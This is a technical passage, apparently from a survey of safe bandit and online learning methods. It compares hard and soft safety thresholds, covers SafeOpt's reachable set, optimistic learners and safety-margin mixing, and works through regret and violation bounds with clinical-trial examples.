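In the trapping argument, each outside action is unsafe under some cost function, but the cost function may differ from action to action. Under any single cost function, a random choice among K actions is unsafe with probability at most 1/K, so a learner with δ of at least 1/K can escape by choosing at random.

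We can find out what remains of the bound by comparing environments, as in the two-action proof. There are now K environments, one for each action that might be unsafe. Until the learner first plays an outside action, it sees the same data in all of them. The probability that this first outside action is action i is therefore also the same in all of them. In the environment where action i is unsafe, the hard threshold limits this probability to δ. Adding up over the K actions, the learner leaves the known action in at most a fraction Kδ of runs, and

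E[R_T] ≥ (1 − Kδ) · c* · T

This requires that no action have higher utility than the best safe action. Otherwise, the runs in which the learner leaves could have negative regret that offsets the regret of the other runs.

With K = 20 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0 for δ = 0.05, 4,000 for δ = 0.01 and 4,900 for δ = 0.001. A learner can achieve the bound of 4,000 by guessing in 20% of runs and staying with the known action in the rest, which makes it unsafe in exactly 1% of runs.

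The same argument covers other trapping sets if we can find K cost functions that agree with the true one inside the set, such that every action outside it is unsafe under at least one of them. One function is enough in the two-action example, and three are enough in the two-dimensional linear example. These three are given by vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to one another. The vectors add up to zero, so their inner products with any action also add up to zero, and for any nonzero action at least one of these products is positive. With δ = 0.05, the learner leaves the zero vector in at most 3 × 0.05 = 15% of runs, so its expected regret in the numerical version above is at least 8,500 over 10,000 rounds.

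So Sridharan and Yoo's conclusion survives in these cases, but "high probability" has to mean a failure probability below 1/K.

### A margin that doesn't help

Suppose action 1 in the two-action example has a cost of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which gives it a safety margin of 0.4. If the threshold applies to expected cost, the learner can use this margin to try action 2. Even if action 2 had the highest possible cost of 1, a strategy that gave it a weight of 0.4 would have an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46, below the threshold of 0.5.

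If every action played must be safe, action 1's margin does not help, because a single play of an unsafe action 2 breaks the threshold, however small its weight. The two-action proof then applies whatever the size of that margin, and the expected regret is still at least 4,750. Pacchiano and colleagues noted this impossibility for actions with nothing in common.

For finite lists of actions, Sridharan and Yoo therefore assume that as long as the learner is undecided about whether some action is safe, the remaining cost functions disagree by at least a fixed amount Δ₀ about the cost of some certified action. The learner can then play the certified action with the most disagreement until it knows whether each action is safe, and then follow the ordinary method. The modified example in which action 1 has a cost of either 0.3 or 0.5 satisfies this assumption with Δ₀ = 0.2.

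They argue that the assumption is also necessary for learning over many rounds. If it fails because the certified actions provide no new information, an adversary can give all of them the worst possible utility and every other action the best. When the actions' costs are unrelated, this happens as soon as the learner knows the costs of the certified ones.

### Comparing only with what the learner can reach

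Safe Bayesian optimisation uses the fact that, in many applications, similar actions have similar costs. Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of an unknown function using a limited number of noisy measurements. It usually models the function as a Gaussian process, which gives a confidence interval at every point, including unmeasured ones. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) added a safety threshold and proposed the SafeOpt algorithm. One of its applications was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for spinal cord injuries, where bad settings are often painful.

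SafeOpt assumes that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance. In the original version, the reward itself must stay above a threshold, but the rule is the same for a cost that must stay below one. If the learner knows the cost of a safe point x′ to within ε, it can certify a point x at distance d when

c(x′) + ε + L·d ≤ γ

Under this rule, a known action with margin λ certifies as safe every action within a distance of (λ − ε)/L, while an action with zero margin certifies nothing new. Sui and colleagues start from the known safe actions and apply the rule repeatedly until it adds nothing more. The result is the reachable set.

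Suppose a stimulator has nine settings, a threshold of 0.5, and costs that change by at most 0.1 from one setting to the next. Utility rises steadily with the setting, from zero at setting 0 to 0.8 at setting 8, so each step up adds 0.1. The learner can measure costs to within ε = 0.02. At the start, it knows only that setting 0 is safe.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
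| Cost | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

From setting 0, the learner can certify settings 1 and 2, because their costs are at most 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.42. From setting 1, it can then certify setting 3, whose cost is at most 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.47. Setting 4 is also safe, but the learner cannot certify it, because the best available bound on its cost is 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.54. The set of certified settings therefore stops growing. Exact measurements would lower this bound only to 0.52.

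Settings 0 to 3 therefore form a trapping set. The best of them earns 0.3, while setting 8 is safe and earns 0.8. A single cost function that keeps rising by 0.1 per setting after setting 3 would make every setting outside the set unsafe, so K = 1. With δ = 0.05, any learner's expected regret against setting 8 is at least 4,750 over 10,000 rounds.

Sui and colleagues change the comparator to the best point inside the reachable set, which in the example is setting 3, because no algorithm that learns the function only to within ε can certify a point outside that set as safe. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt plays only safe points and, after a finite number of rounds, identifies one whose value is within ε of the best reachable value.

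Reaching that point takes deliberate exploration. SafeOpt considers the certified points that might be the best or might help certify new ones, and plays the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that always plays the certified point with the highest plausible reward. They ran both for 100 rounds on 100 random functions, with 100 safe starting points for each function. The simpler rule had higher regret on average because it sometimes failed to sample low-reward points at the edge of the safe region and got stuck at a local optimum. A third method that ignored safety had negative regret because it could find better points outside the reachable set.

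Later work still compares the learner with the best reachable point but changes how the learner certifies points as safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves a similar guarantee when the safety constraints are separate from the objective. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) relies on the Gaussian process alone instead of a known limit on how fast the function changes. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still guarantees only the best reachable point, and the algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still needs an initial set of safe points. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for robots, guarantees the global optimum only when it is also the best reachable point.

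The new comparator separates the loss that a better algorithm could avoid from the loss that comes from knowing too little at the start. It doesn't improve anyone's outcome, so a patient at setting 3 still gets 0.3 when a safe setting worth 0.8 exists. It can also make a guarantee almost empty. In the two-action example, the reachable set contains only action 1, so a learner that repeats action 1 forever has no regret.

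*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) makes the related criticism that the reachable set depends on the starting points and may not include the true safe optimum. Its algorithm avoids this problem by assuming a richer set of starting points. When costs are linear, the number of starting points only has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

Even inside the reachable set, a learner can incur high regret on the way to a good final answer. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, point out that expanding the safe set may require playing many poor actions. They achieve sublinear regret against the global safe optimum by assuming that the cost increases with one variable, such as a drug dose, and that the variable's lowest level is always safe. If the stimulator's costs behaved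 like this, setting 8 couldn't be safe when setting 5 wasn't. The variable is also continuous, so the learner can approach the threshold in arbitrarily small steps.

Losalka and Scarlett must also assume an upper limit on how fast utility rises with this variable and a lower limit on how fast cost rises with it. They argue that such assumptions are unavoidable in general. If cost hardly rose near the threshold, even a tiny error in its estimate would leave the learner unsure whether a wide range of doses was safe, and some of these might be much more useful than the ones it had certified.

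## How a soft threshold restores sublinear regret

The stimulator in the last section got stuck at setting 3 because the learner couldn't certify setting 4, and the best settings lay beyond it. Under a soft threshold, the learner can try settings without certifying them first, as long as its cumulative violation V_T grows more slowly than T. It can go straight to setting 8, which has the highest utility, and measure the cost there. Setting 8 happens to be safe, so the learner would earn 0.8 from the first round without any violation. But it couldn't have known this in advance, because costs may rise by up to 0.1 per setting. Setting 8 could have had a cost of 1, and the learner would have found out by exposing a patient to it.

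### An optimistic learner, step by step

The usual algorithm uses optimistic estimates for every action. The lowest plausible cost is the observed average cost minus the confidence width, and the highest plausible utility is the observed average utility plus the width. An action the learner has never played has a lowest plausible cost of 0 and a highest plausible utility of 1. Each round has four steps.

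1. The learner computes the lowest plausible cost and highest plausible utility of every action.
2. It forms the optimistic set, which contains every strategy whose expected cost would be at most γ if all actions had their lowest plausible costs.
3. Within this set, it chooses the strategy that would have the highest expected utility if all actions had their highest plausible utilities.
4. It draws an action from this strategy, observes a utility and a cost, and updates that action's averages and widths.

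In round 1, the optimistic set contains every strategy, so the learner doesn't need to know a safe one. The third step is a small linear programme. With a single threshold, it always has a solution that mixes at most two actions.

The earlier coin example shows how the set shrinks. There, γ = 0.5, one action has utility 0.3 and cost 0.2, and the other has utility 0.9 and cost 0.8. Suppose the learner knows the utilities, its observed average costs are exactly right, and both widths are 0.1. The lowest plausible costs are then 0.1 and 0.7, so the learner plays the second action with probability 2/3, the highest that appears safe. The true expected cost of that strategy is 0.6, which is 0.1 above γ. When the widths have shrunk to 0.01, the probability falls to about 0.52 and the expected cost to 0.51. As the widths shrink further, the strategy approaches the fair coin, which is the best safe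 strategy, from the unsafe side.

### Where the √T comes from

The argument for both bounds assumes that all confidence intervals are valid, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

The best safe strategy x⋆ is in the optimistic set in every round, because its true expected cost is at most γ and its lowest plausible cost is no higher than its true cost. If the learner chooses another strategy x_t, the highest plausible utility of x_t must be at least that of x⋆, which is at least u(x⋆). The regret in that round is therefore at most the amount by which the learner overestimated the utility of x_t. This is at most twice the average width, because the observed average can be one width too high and the learner adds another width. The same argument works for an ordinary bandit, except that the threshold adds the requirement that x⋆ stay in the optimistic set.

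Violation works the same way. The strategy x_t is in the optimistic set, so its lowest plausible cost is at most γ, and its true cost is at most two widths higher. If w_t is the average of the actions' widths, weighted by their probabilities in x_t, then

max(0, c(x_t) − γ) ≤ 2w_t

It remains to add up the widths. After n plays, an action's width is √(L/(2n)), where L is the logarithm of twice the number of intervals divided by δ. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, the widths over N plays of one action add up to at most √(2LN), plus at most 1 for the first play, when there are no data. With K actions, the total is largest when the learner divides its T rounds equally among them, which gives K·√(2L·T/K) = √(2LKT). Both R_T and V_T are therefore at most about

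2√(2LKT)

plus another term of order √T, because w_t is an average over the strategy but the learner gets data only on the action that it draws.

For two actions with unknown costs and utilities and δ = 0.05, the main term is about 1,500 after 10,000 rounds (0.15 per round) and 17,400 after a million (0.017 per round).

Under the soft threshold, R_T and V_T are both Θ(√T). The derivation doesn't use a known safe strategy, so the regret doesn't depend on such a strategy's safety margin. A learner whose only known safe strategy sits exactly on the threshold must have linear regret under the hard threshold, but under the soft one it does no worse than a learner with a large margin. Bernasconi and colleagues proved the corresponding result for trees of decisions.

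The symbol Θ means that √T is also a lower limit, and a variant of the two-action example shows why. Suppose the unfamiliar action has an average cost of either 0.4975 or 0.5025, and every observed cost is 0 or 1. Even after 10,000 plays, a learner that guesses from the observed average is wrong about 31% of the time. To keep its regret low when the average cost is 0.4975, the learner has to play the action in most rounds. Because it can hardly tell the two cases apart, it will often do the same when the average cost is 0.5025. Exceeding the threshold by 0.0025 in each of 10,000 rounds adds up to a violation of 25, which is a quarter of √T. The same argument applies to longer runs if we shrink the difference between the two costs in proportion to 1/√T.

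### The two-action example again

In the original example, action 1 has a known cost of 0.5 and action 2 costs either 0.4 or 0.6. If the learner also knows the utilities, it needs confidence intervals only for the cost of action 2, at most one per round. This gives L = ln(2T/δ), which is about 12.9 for T = 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05.

If action 2 costs 0.4, its lowest plausible cost never rises above 0.4 while the intervals are valid. The learner therefore never rules out action 2 and plays it in every round, with no regret and no violation.

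If action 2 costs 0.6, the learner also starts by playing it, at an excess of 0.1 per round. The lowest plausible cost is at least 0.6 minus two widths, so the learner must drop the action once the width falls below 0.05. This happens after about

2·ln(2T/δ)/0.1² ≈ 2,580 plays

for a cumulative violation of about 258. After that, it plays action 1 for the rest of the run. The figure of 2,580 allows for the most misleading data compatible with valid intervals. In a typical run, the observed average would be close to 0.6 and the learner would drop action 2 after about 645 plays, with a violation of about 64.

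| | Hard threshold | Soft threshold, optimistic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Regret if action 2 costs 0.4 | at least 4,750 on average | 0 |
| Violation if action 2 costs 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret if action 2 costs 0.6 | 0 for a learner that always plays action 1 | 0 or negative |
| Violation if action 2 costs 0.6 | 0 | at most 258 |

The figures for the soft threshold hold in at least 95% of runs. In the rest, misleading data could make the learner abandon action 2 even though it is safe and lose up to 5,000, so its average regret in the cheap case is at most 250. Lowering δ to 0.0001 reduces this bound to 0.5 and raises the violation in the costly case only from 258 to about 382.

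The optimistic learner's guarantee holds for any cost of action 2, including those in the table below, and the algorithm doesn't use the fact that the cost is either 0.4 or 0.6. A learner that used this fact could decide between the two values after the 461 plays calculated earlier, with a violation of about 46.

| True cost of action 2 | Most plays before the learner drops it | Largest cumulative violation |
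|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | all 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.55 | all 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.60 | 2,580 | 258 |
| 0.70 | 645 | 129 |
| 0.90 | 162 | 65 |

The learner quickly recognises an action that far exceeds the threshold, and an action that barely exceeds it adds little to the total violation even if the learner never notices. The worst case is in between, where the excess is just small enough to escape detection for the whole run. Over 10,000 rounds, this is an excess of about 0.051, which produces a total violation of about 508. Over a million rounds, the worst-case violation is about 5,900, which is less than twelve times as large, while the hard threshold's regret grows a hundredfold.

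These numbers assume that the learner knows the cost of action 1. If it had to estimate that cost too, its optimistic estimate would always let it play action 2 a little. The violations would then shrink as data accumulated but would not stop after 2,580 plays.

### When the total grows only logarithmically

In the example with a cost of 0.6, the largest violation rises only from 258 to about 350 when the run is a hundred times longer. The learner can rule out an action with a fixed excess after a number of plays proportional to ln T, and the violations then end. The √T rate arises when the problem changes with T, with the excess chosen to make the violation as large as possible for a run of that length.

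In *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, Chen (2024) develops this observation into a theory of "doubly optimistic" bandits, in work with Aditya Gangrade and Venkatesh Saligrama. The name refers to optimism about both utility and safety, as in the algorithm above. With finitely many actions, regret and cumulative violation both grow logarithmically with the number of rounds. Lower bounds match this growth and the dependence on the gaps between actions. The gaps matter because an unsafe action takes more plays to rule out when it exceeds the safety threshold by less.

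These results use different measures from the rest of this section. Chen compares the learner with the best single safe action instead of the best safe mixture, and counts a round's regret as zero if the learner earns more than that action. A high utility from an unsafe action therefore can't make up for a poor choice in another round. Chen justifies this with the example of a clinical trial, where alternating between useless placebos and effective but harmful doses does no good.

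In the coin example, regret depends heavily on the comparator. A learner that settles on the best single safe action has low regret by Chen's measure, but it loses 3,000 over 10,000 rounds compared with the fair coin. An optimistic learner that is allowed to mix actions avoids this loss but keeps violating the threshold, because it always plays the higher-cost action slightly too often. If it knows the utilities and its observed averages are accurate, its cumulative violation is roughly 700 after 10,000 rounds and grows like √T.

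Chen's results for linear bandits, where actions are vectors and cost depends linearly on them, allow for this too. Regret is still logarithmic, but the guarantee for violation ranges from log T to √T. A mixture's expected cost is also linear in its probabilities, so the slower rate in the coin example isn't surprising.

### Related costs and changing utilities

The optimistic set doesn't require a separate cost for every action. The second version of the algorithm in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, which drops the pessimistic set, lets an ordinary online learning method choose among all actions that at least one compatible cost function makes safe. The learner's regret is then no more than that method's regret, and the sum of c(a_t) − γ over all rounds is at most

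αT + 20·R·E/α

for any α > 0. Here R limits the total squared error of the method that predicts costs, and E is the eluder dimension of the class when differences below α don't count. The first term covers rounds where the compatible functions disagree by less than α about the action played. The second covers rounds with more disagreement, which the eluder dimension limits in number. For linear costs in d variables, R and E are both of order d up to logarithms, so choosing α = d/√T gives a total of order d√T up to logarithms.

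As stated, this bound limits only the net violation, but its proof shows that it also applies to V_T, which counts safe rounds as zero. In each round, some compatible function makes the chosen action safe. The true function is also compatible, so the true excess can't be larger than the disagreement between the two. That disagreement is never negative, so it still limits the excess when safe rounds count as zero.

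Sridharan and Yoo point out that their quantity V_κ, which measures how hard it is to stay safe in every round, appears in neither bound. In their example with linear costs, a learner under the hard threshold would have to play the zero vector in every round. An optimistic learner can play (0, 1) in round 1, earn the highest utility, and observe the action's cost. The action is safe if the unknown vector f is (1, 0) and has the largest possible cost if f is (0, 1).

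This result still requires the learner to work out the utility of every action after each round. COLB, an algorithm by Genalti and colleagues, needs only the utility of the action played. Their setting also lets an adversary change the utilities from round to round, while the mean costs stay fixed. Always choosing the strategy that looks best no longer works, because an adversary that knows this rule can make that strategy do badly. COLB therefore changes its strategy gradually.

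After each round, COLB updates its estimates of costs and utilities and shifts probability towards the actions that appear more useful. It chooses the next strategy from the optimistic set, penalizing large changes and probabilities close to zero. It also gives every action a probability of at least 1/T. Since this minimum can conflict with the cost threshold, COLB loosens the threshold by K/T, which adds at most K to the cumulative violation.

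With high probability, COLB's violation is at most of order √(KT·ln(TKm/δ)) for m constraints, which matches the lower bound of Bernasconi and colleagues up to constant factors. COLB's regret bound can be much smaller than √T. If we define an action's loss as 1 minus its utility, the regret is of order √(K·L⋆) up to logarithms, where L⋆ is the total loss of the best safe strategy. If that strategy loses 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds, L⋆ is 100, and the bound is a tenth of what it would be if the strategy lost the maximum of 1 per round. The violation bound doesn't shrink with L⋆, so there can still be many unsafe rounds even when the best safe strategy loses little.

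The size of the constants also matters, because with COLB's wider confidence intervals the guarantee would allow an optimistic learner in the two-action example to play an action of cost 0.6 for all 10,000 rounds.

The optimistic set that Genalti and colleagues use can include unsafe strategies. In the first round it contains every strategy, and their theorem limits the violations without excluding them. They call it the "safe decision space" and write that choosing from it keeps expected costs below the thresholds in every round with high probability, which can't be literally true. For the hard threshold, they use a second algorithm, which mixes COLB's strategy with one known to be strictly safe.

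### An idea that began with known constraints

According to Sridharan and Yoo, work on limiting total violation instead of requiring safety in every round began with a 2012 paper by Mehrdad Mahdavi, Rong Jin and Tianbao Yang on online convex optimisation with "long-term constraints". In that paper, the constraints are fixed and the learner knows them, so it could satisfy them in every round. But finding the nearest permitted point each time can mean solving a difficult geometric problem. Allowing temporary violations reduces the computation needed in each round.

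Mahdavi and colleagues obtained regret of order √T and total violation of order T^(3/4), or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In 2020, Hao Yu and Michael Neely reduced the total violation to a constant while keeping regret at √T. Both results assume known constraints and allow safe rounds to offset violations in the total, so they don't contradict the √T lower bound for unknown costs. When the learner has to discover what is safe, relaxing the threshold reduces computing time and also lets the learner collect data that a hard threshold would forbid.

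### What a small total can hide

The optimistic learner's violations come early. In the two-action example with a cost of 0.6, all of the violation falls on at most the first 2,580 patients, and later patients benefit from what the learner has learned. If the trial had only 2,000 patients, the learner could give the unsafe treatment to all of them without breaking the guarantee. Even in a typical run, it would give that treatment to about 565 patients before stopping.

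Individual violations can also be large. Suppose the new treatment causes an adverse event in every patient, so its cost is 1. With the intervals above, the learner drops it after 26 plays, for a cumulative violation of 13. That is far lower than the 258 that a treatment of cost 0.6 can reach, yet 26 patients in a row have suffered an adverse event, and any doctor would have stopped much sooner. Sharper confidence intervals would reduce the number of adverse events, but a learner that starts without information about a treatment can't avoid the first one.

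A sublinear violation can still be large. A violation of T^0.9, for example, comes to about 4,000 after 10,000 rounds. Even at the better √T rate, whether the total is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. If cost is the probability of an adverse event, a violation of 258 means 258 more events on average than the threshold would have allowed in those rounds, and those events could be headaches or deaths.

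One can reply that the total violation is known to be limited before the trial starts. Whatever the true cost of action 2, the violation over 10,000 rounds is at most about 508 with 95% probability, or 0.051 per patient. An ethics committee can consider this figure and decide to shorten the trial, test fewer treatments or not start at all. It can also compare the figure with the number of recoveries lost through caution. If utility is the probability of recovery, the hard threshold loses at least 4,750 recoveries on average when the new treatment is safe. If a recovery counts as much as an avoided adverse event, experimenting is worthwhile unless the treatment has more than about a 95% chance of being dangerous, even if we ignore the extra recoveries a dangerous treatment would produce.

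This reply is weaker for a clinical trial than for app notifications, because the patients who bear the early risk don't benefit from the result. The figure of 508 also depends on mean costs staying the same and on the learner seeing each cost before its next decision. If adverse events take a year to appear, the learner could treat patients for a year before its estimate of the cost improved.

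## How a known safety margin makes the hard threshold learnable

Under a soft threshold, the learner discovers the cost of an unfamiliar treatment by exposing some early patients to more risk than the threshold allows. The hard threshold forbids this, but the learner can still collect data if it knows a strategy whose cost is below the threshold by some margin. For example, if we lower the cost of action 1 in the two-action example from 0.5 to 0.4, that action has a safety margin λ of 0.1.

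The threshold γ is still 0.5, and the actions still have utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The learner knows these values, but it knows only that the cost of action 2 is somewhere from 0 to 1.

### Using the margin to collect data

If a strategy plays action 2 with probability q, and action 2 has cost c, the expected cost is 0.4(1 − q) + cq. In the worst case c is 1, and the expected cost is 0.4 + 0.6q, which stays within the threshold as long as q is at most 1/6. The learner can therefore play action 2 with probability 1/6 in round 1 without knowing anything about it. Even if it never raised this probability, it would observe action 2 about 1,667 times over 10,000 rounds.

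As data come in, the highest plausible cost of action 2 falls. Call it u. The mixture is safe for every cost up to u if

(1 − q)(γ − λ) + qu ≤ γ

and solving for q gives the largest permitted weight,

q = λ / (λ + u − γ)

when u is above γ. Once u has fallen to γ or below, the learner can play action 2 in every round.

| Highest plausible cost of action 2 | Largest permitted weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
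| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 or less | 1 |

A larger weight lets the learner collect data faster, which lowers u and allows a still larger weight. If action 2 costs 0.4 and the observed average is accurate throughout, the learner reaches a weight of 1 after about 1,200 rounds, having played action 2 about 645 times. It has no regret after that.

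If action 2 has a cost of 0.6, the learner can never give it a weight of 1. The best safe strategy is an equal mixture, with an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and a utility of 0.5. The learner approaches this mixture from the safe side, unlike the optimistic learner in the last section, which approached its best mixture from the unsafe side.

| True cost of action 2 | Regret if the learner never plays it | Regret with accurate averages | Regret with the most misleading valid data |
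|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5,000 | about 270 | about 1,080 |
| 0.6 | 2,500 | about 720 | about 1,160 |

The last two columns are averages over the learner's random draws. The confidence intervals are valid in at least 95% of runs, and in those runs every strategy the learner chooses is safe.

### Where the √T/λ comes from

In each round, the learner loses utility because it gives action 2 less weight than the best safe strategy does. If the learner's weight on action 2 is q, the best safe weight is q⋆, and the two actions differ in utility by Δ, then the loss is Δ(q⋆ − q).

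If action 2 is unsafe on its own, q⋆ is λ/(λ + c − γ), and subtracting the two fractions gives

q⋆ − q = q⋆ · q · (u − c)/λ

If action 2 is safe, q⋆ is 1, and the difference is q(u − γ)/λ. In both cases it is at most q(u − c)/λ. With valid intervals, u is at most two confidence widths above c, so

loss in one round ≤ (2Δ/λ) · q · w

where w is the current width for action 2.

The factor q keeps the total under control. It is the probability that the learner plays action 2 in this round, so q·w is the average amount that the round adds to the sum of the widths over all plays of action 2. As the last section showed, that sum is at most about √(2LT), where L is the logarithm that comes from the union bound. The regret is therefore at most about

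(2Δ/λ) · √(2LT)

which is of order √T/λ up to logarithms. Rounds in which the learner gives action 2 little weight can be expensive, but a small weight also means that it is using up its uncertainty slowly.

For 10,000 rounds this formula gives about 5,080, which is no better than never playing action 2. The bound is crude, as the table shows, and becomes informative only in longer runs. Over a million rounds it gives about 59,000, compared with a loss of 500,000 for a learner that stays with action 1 when action 2 is safe. When the cost is 0.6 and the averages are accurate, the regret rises from about 720 over 10,000 rounds to about 10,200 over a million, which is about fourteen times the regret for a hundred times as many rounds.

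### The learner spends the margin

The best safe strategy uses up a hospital's initial safety margin of 0.1. If action 2 has a risk of 0.6, this strategy raises the average patient's risk from 0.4 to 0.5, because a lower risk would mean less utility. Over 10,000 patients, that is 1,000 more adverse events than under the standard treatment, even though the strategy satisfies the hard threshold.

Even if the new treatment harms every patient who receives it, the best safe strategy still gives it a weight of 1/6, so it harms about 1,667 patients. In the last section, the optimistic learner gave up such a treatment after 26 plays, but only because action 1 had no safety margin. With a margin of 0.1, a learner would settle on the same mixture under the soft threshold as under the hard one. If the hospital finds this unacceptable, it needs to limit the cost of each action, not just the strategy's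 expected cost.

Dragazis and Pacchiano proposed that the realised cost should exceed the threshold with only a small probability in each round, which allows much less initial use of an unfamiliar treatment. Suppose that probability may be at most 5%, including the chance from the learner's random choice of treatment, and the standard treatment exceeds the threshold in 1% of cases. If we treat the probability of exceeding the threshold as the cost, the limit is 0.05 and the margin is 0.04. The mixing formula then allows an unfamiliar treatment an initial weight of 0.04/0.99, or about 4%.

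### A matching lower bound

Bernasconi and colleagues proved that regret under the hard threshold is Θ(√T/λ) when the margin λ is known and above zero. No algorithm can therefore improve on the mixing learner's worst-case regret by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

A variant of the example shows why the margin has to appear. Suppose every observed cost is 0 or 1, and action 2 has a mean cost of either 0.5 or 0.505. If the mean is 0.505, the learner can give action 2 a weight of at most 0.1/0.105, or about 0.952. If the mean is 0.5, the best weight is 1, and a learner that stays at 0.952 loses about 0.024 per round, or 238 over the run.

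To go above 0.952, the learner needs evidence that the mean is not 0.505, and it may wrongly reject 0.505 in at most 5% of runs. Even with 10,000 observations of action 2, the best test with that error rate detects a mean of 0.5 in only about 26% of runs. In the other 74%, the learner stays at or below 0.952, so its expected regret is at least 176. For longer runs, we can shrink the difference between the two means in proportion to 1/√T. The loss from staying at the lower weight is then about 0.25·√T/λ.

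If the margin also shrinks as the number of rounds grows, with λ = 1/√T, it is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. The permitted weight in the costlier case is then 0.01/0.015, or two thirds, and the learner's expected regret is at least about 1,230. For a million rounds, the margin is 0.001 and the difference between the means is 0.0005. The permitted weight is again two thirds, and the expected regret is at least about 123,000. The average loss per round hasn't fallen, which is consistent with √T/λ, since that equals T when λ = 1/√T. Over any fixed number of rounds, a sufficiently small margin is therefore nearly as bad as the zero margin in the impossibility result.

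The same is true of the mixing learner. With a margin of 0.01, it starts by giving action 2 a weight of only 1/51. If action 2 has a cost of 0.4, the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is about 2,700 when its averages are accurate and about 4,870 with the most misleading valid data, out of a possible 5,000.

Allowing a few violations doesn't remove the dependence on the margin. In the variant above, a learner that played action 2 in every round when its mean cost was 0.505 would have a cumulative violation of 50, which is half of √T. A learner whose violations must total much less than √T can't do this either. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves more generally that, in problems where decisions also affect later situations, any algorithm that keeps its violation at o(√T) must have a regret bound that depends on the margin of the strictly safe strategy.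 A learner can avoid this dependence only by accepting violations of order √T, which the soft threshold allows.

For the same kind of problem, *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) gives a lower bound that depends differently on the margin. In episodes of H steps, the regret is at least H/(24m²), where m is the known safe choice's margin minus a safety parameter of the problem. For a fixed m, this bound doesn't grow with the number of episodes. But if there are T episodes and m is only 1/√T, the bound is HT/24, which is again linear in T.

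### Aim optimistically, then shrink

With more than two actions, the learner also has to decide what to mix with its known strategy x₀. Most algorithms in this section share a design that combines the optimistic and pessimistic sets. In the simplest version, each round goes as follows.

1. The learner picks a target from the optimistic set, the strategy with the highest plausible utility among those that might be safe.
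2. It computes the highest plausible cost u of this target.
3. It mixes the target with x₀, giving the target the largest weight that keeps the mixture's highest plausible cost at or below γ.
4. It draws an action from the mixture, observes the result and updates its estimates.

The third step keeps every strategy inside the pessimistic set. The first step directs the learner's experiments towards strategies that might be worth playing. If the learner always played the certified strategy that looked best, it could get stuck, like the simpler rule that Sui and colleagues tested against SafeOpt.

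This design also explains why a margin rules out the trapping sets described earlier. Let l be the target's lowest plausible cost, which is at most γ because the target is in the optimistic set. The weight that the learner leaves on x₀ is

1 − q = q(u − γ)/λ ≤ q(u − l)/λ

The cost functions still compatible with the data differ by as much as u − l on the target, so they differ by as much as q(u − l) on the mixture the learner plays. The utility lost by mixing is therefore at most Δ/λ times q(u − l), where Δ is the difference in utility between the target and x₀. In the terms of Sridharan and Yoo, V_κ is never positive when κ = Δ/λ. Whenever the learner loses utility through caution, it gains a proportionate amount of information, and its total uncertainty is limited.

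*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same result without an explicit mixing step. Its algorithm, OPLB, chooses directly from the pessimistic set but inflates its upper estimate of every strategy's utility. It multiplies the confidence widths for utilities by (2 + λ)/λ, which is 21 for a margin λ of 0.1, and leaves the widths for costs unchanged.

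OPLB needs this exaggeration because the pessimistic set may not contain the best safe strategy. The usual argument for optimistic learning requires the chosen strategy to look at least as good as the best safe one. The set does contain a mixture of the best safe strategy and x₀, but that mixture has lower utility. The wider utility intervals make up the difference while the learner is uncertain, and they shrink as it learns. Up to logarithmic factors, Pacchiano and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d√T/λ for actions with d features, and √(KT)/λ for K separate actions.

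*A General Framework for Safe Decision Making* (Bernasconi et al., 2022) extended the approach to decision problems in general. Its algorithm, BAN-SOLO, uses convex duality to manage exploration, and again combines regret of order √T with a high probability of safety in every round.

### When every action must be safe

Mixing doesn't help if each action has to be safe on its own, because the learner will sometimes draw the unfamiliar one. But some actions come in different strengths. A doctor who isn't allowed to give a full dose of a new drug to one patient in ten may still be able to give every patient a tenth of a dose.

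In the linear example, an action a has cost f·a, and the unknown vector f has length at most 1. If we raise the threshold from zero to b = 0.1, the zero vector has a margin of 0.1. The learner can then certify every vector of length up to 0.1 as safe, not just the zero vector, because none of them has a cost above 0.1. It can test each direction with a short vector and try longer ones as it gathers evidence that they are safe.

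For linear costs, Sridharan and Yoo therefore scale down the recommended action until it passes the pessimistic test. The calculation is the same as for mixtures, with b in place of λ. Setting κ = 1/b in their general bound removes the term for caution, leaving a term of order (d/b)√T, up to logarithms, plus the regret of the ordinary online learning method.

Scaling an action down gives less information per round than mixing it in with a small probability. A learner that plays an action with probability 0.1 observes its full effect in about a tenth of the rounds, so it needs ten times as many rounds to reach a given precision as it would by playing the action every time. A learner that plays a vector of length 0.1 in every round observes a tenth of the effect with the same noise, so it needs a hundred times as many rounds as it would with a vector of length 1. When the margin is small, this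 slows the start considerably but does not change the √T rate.

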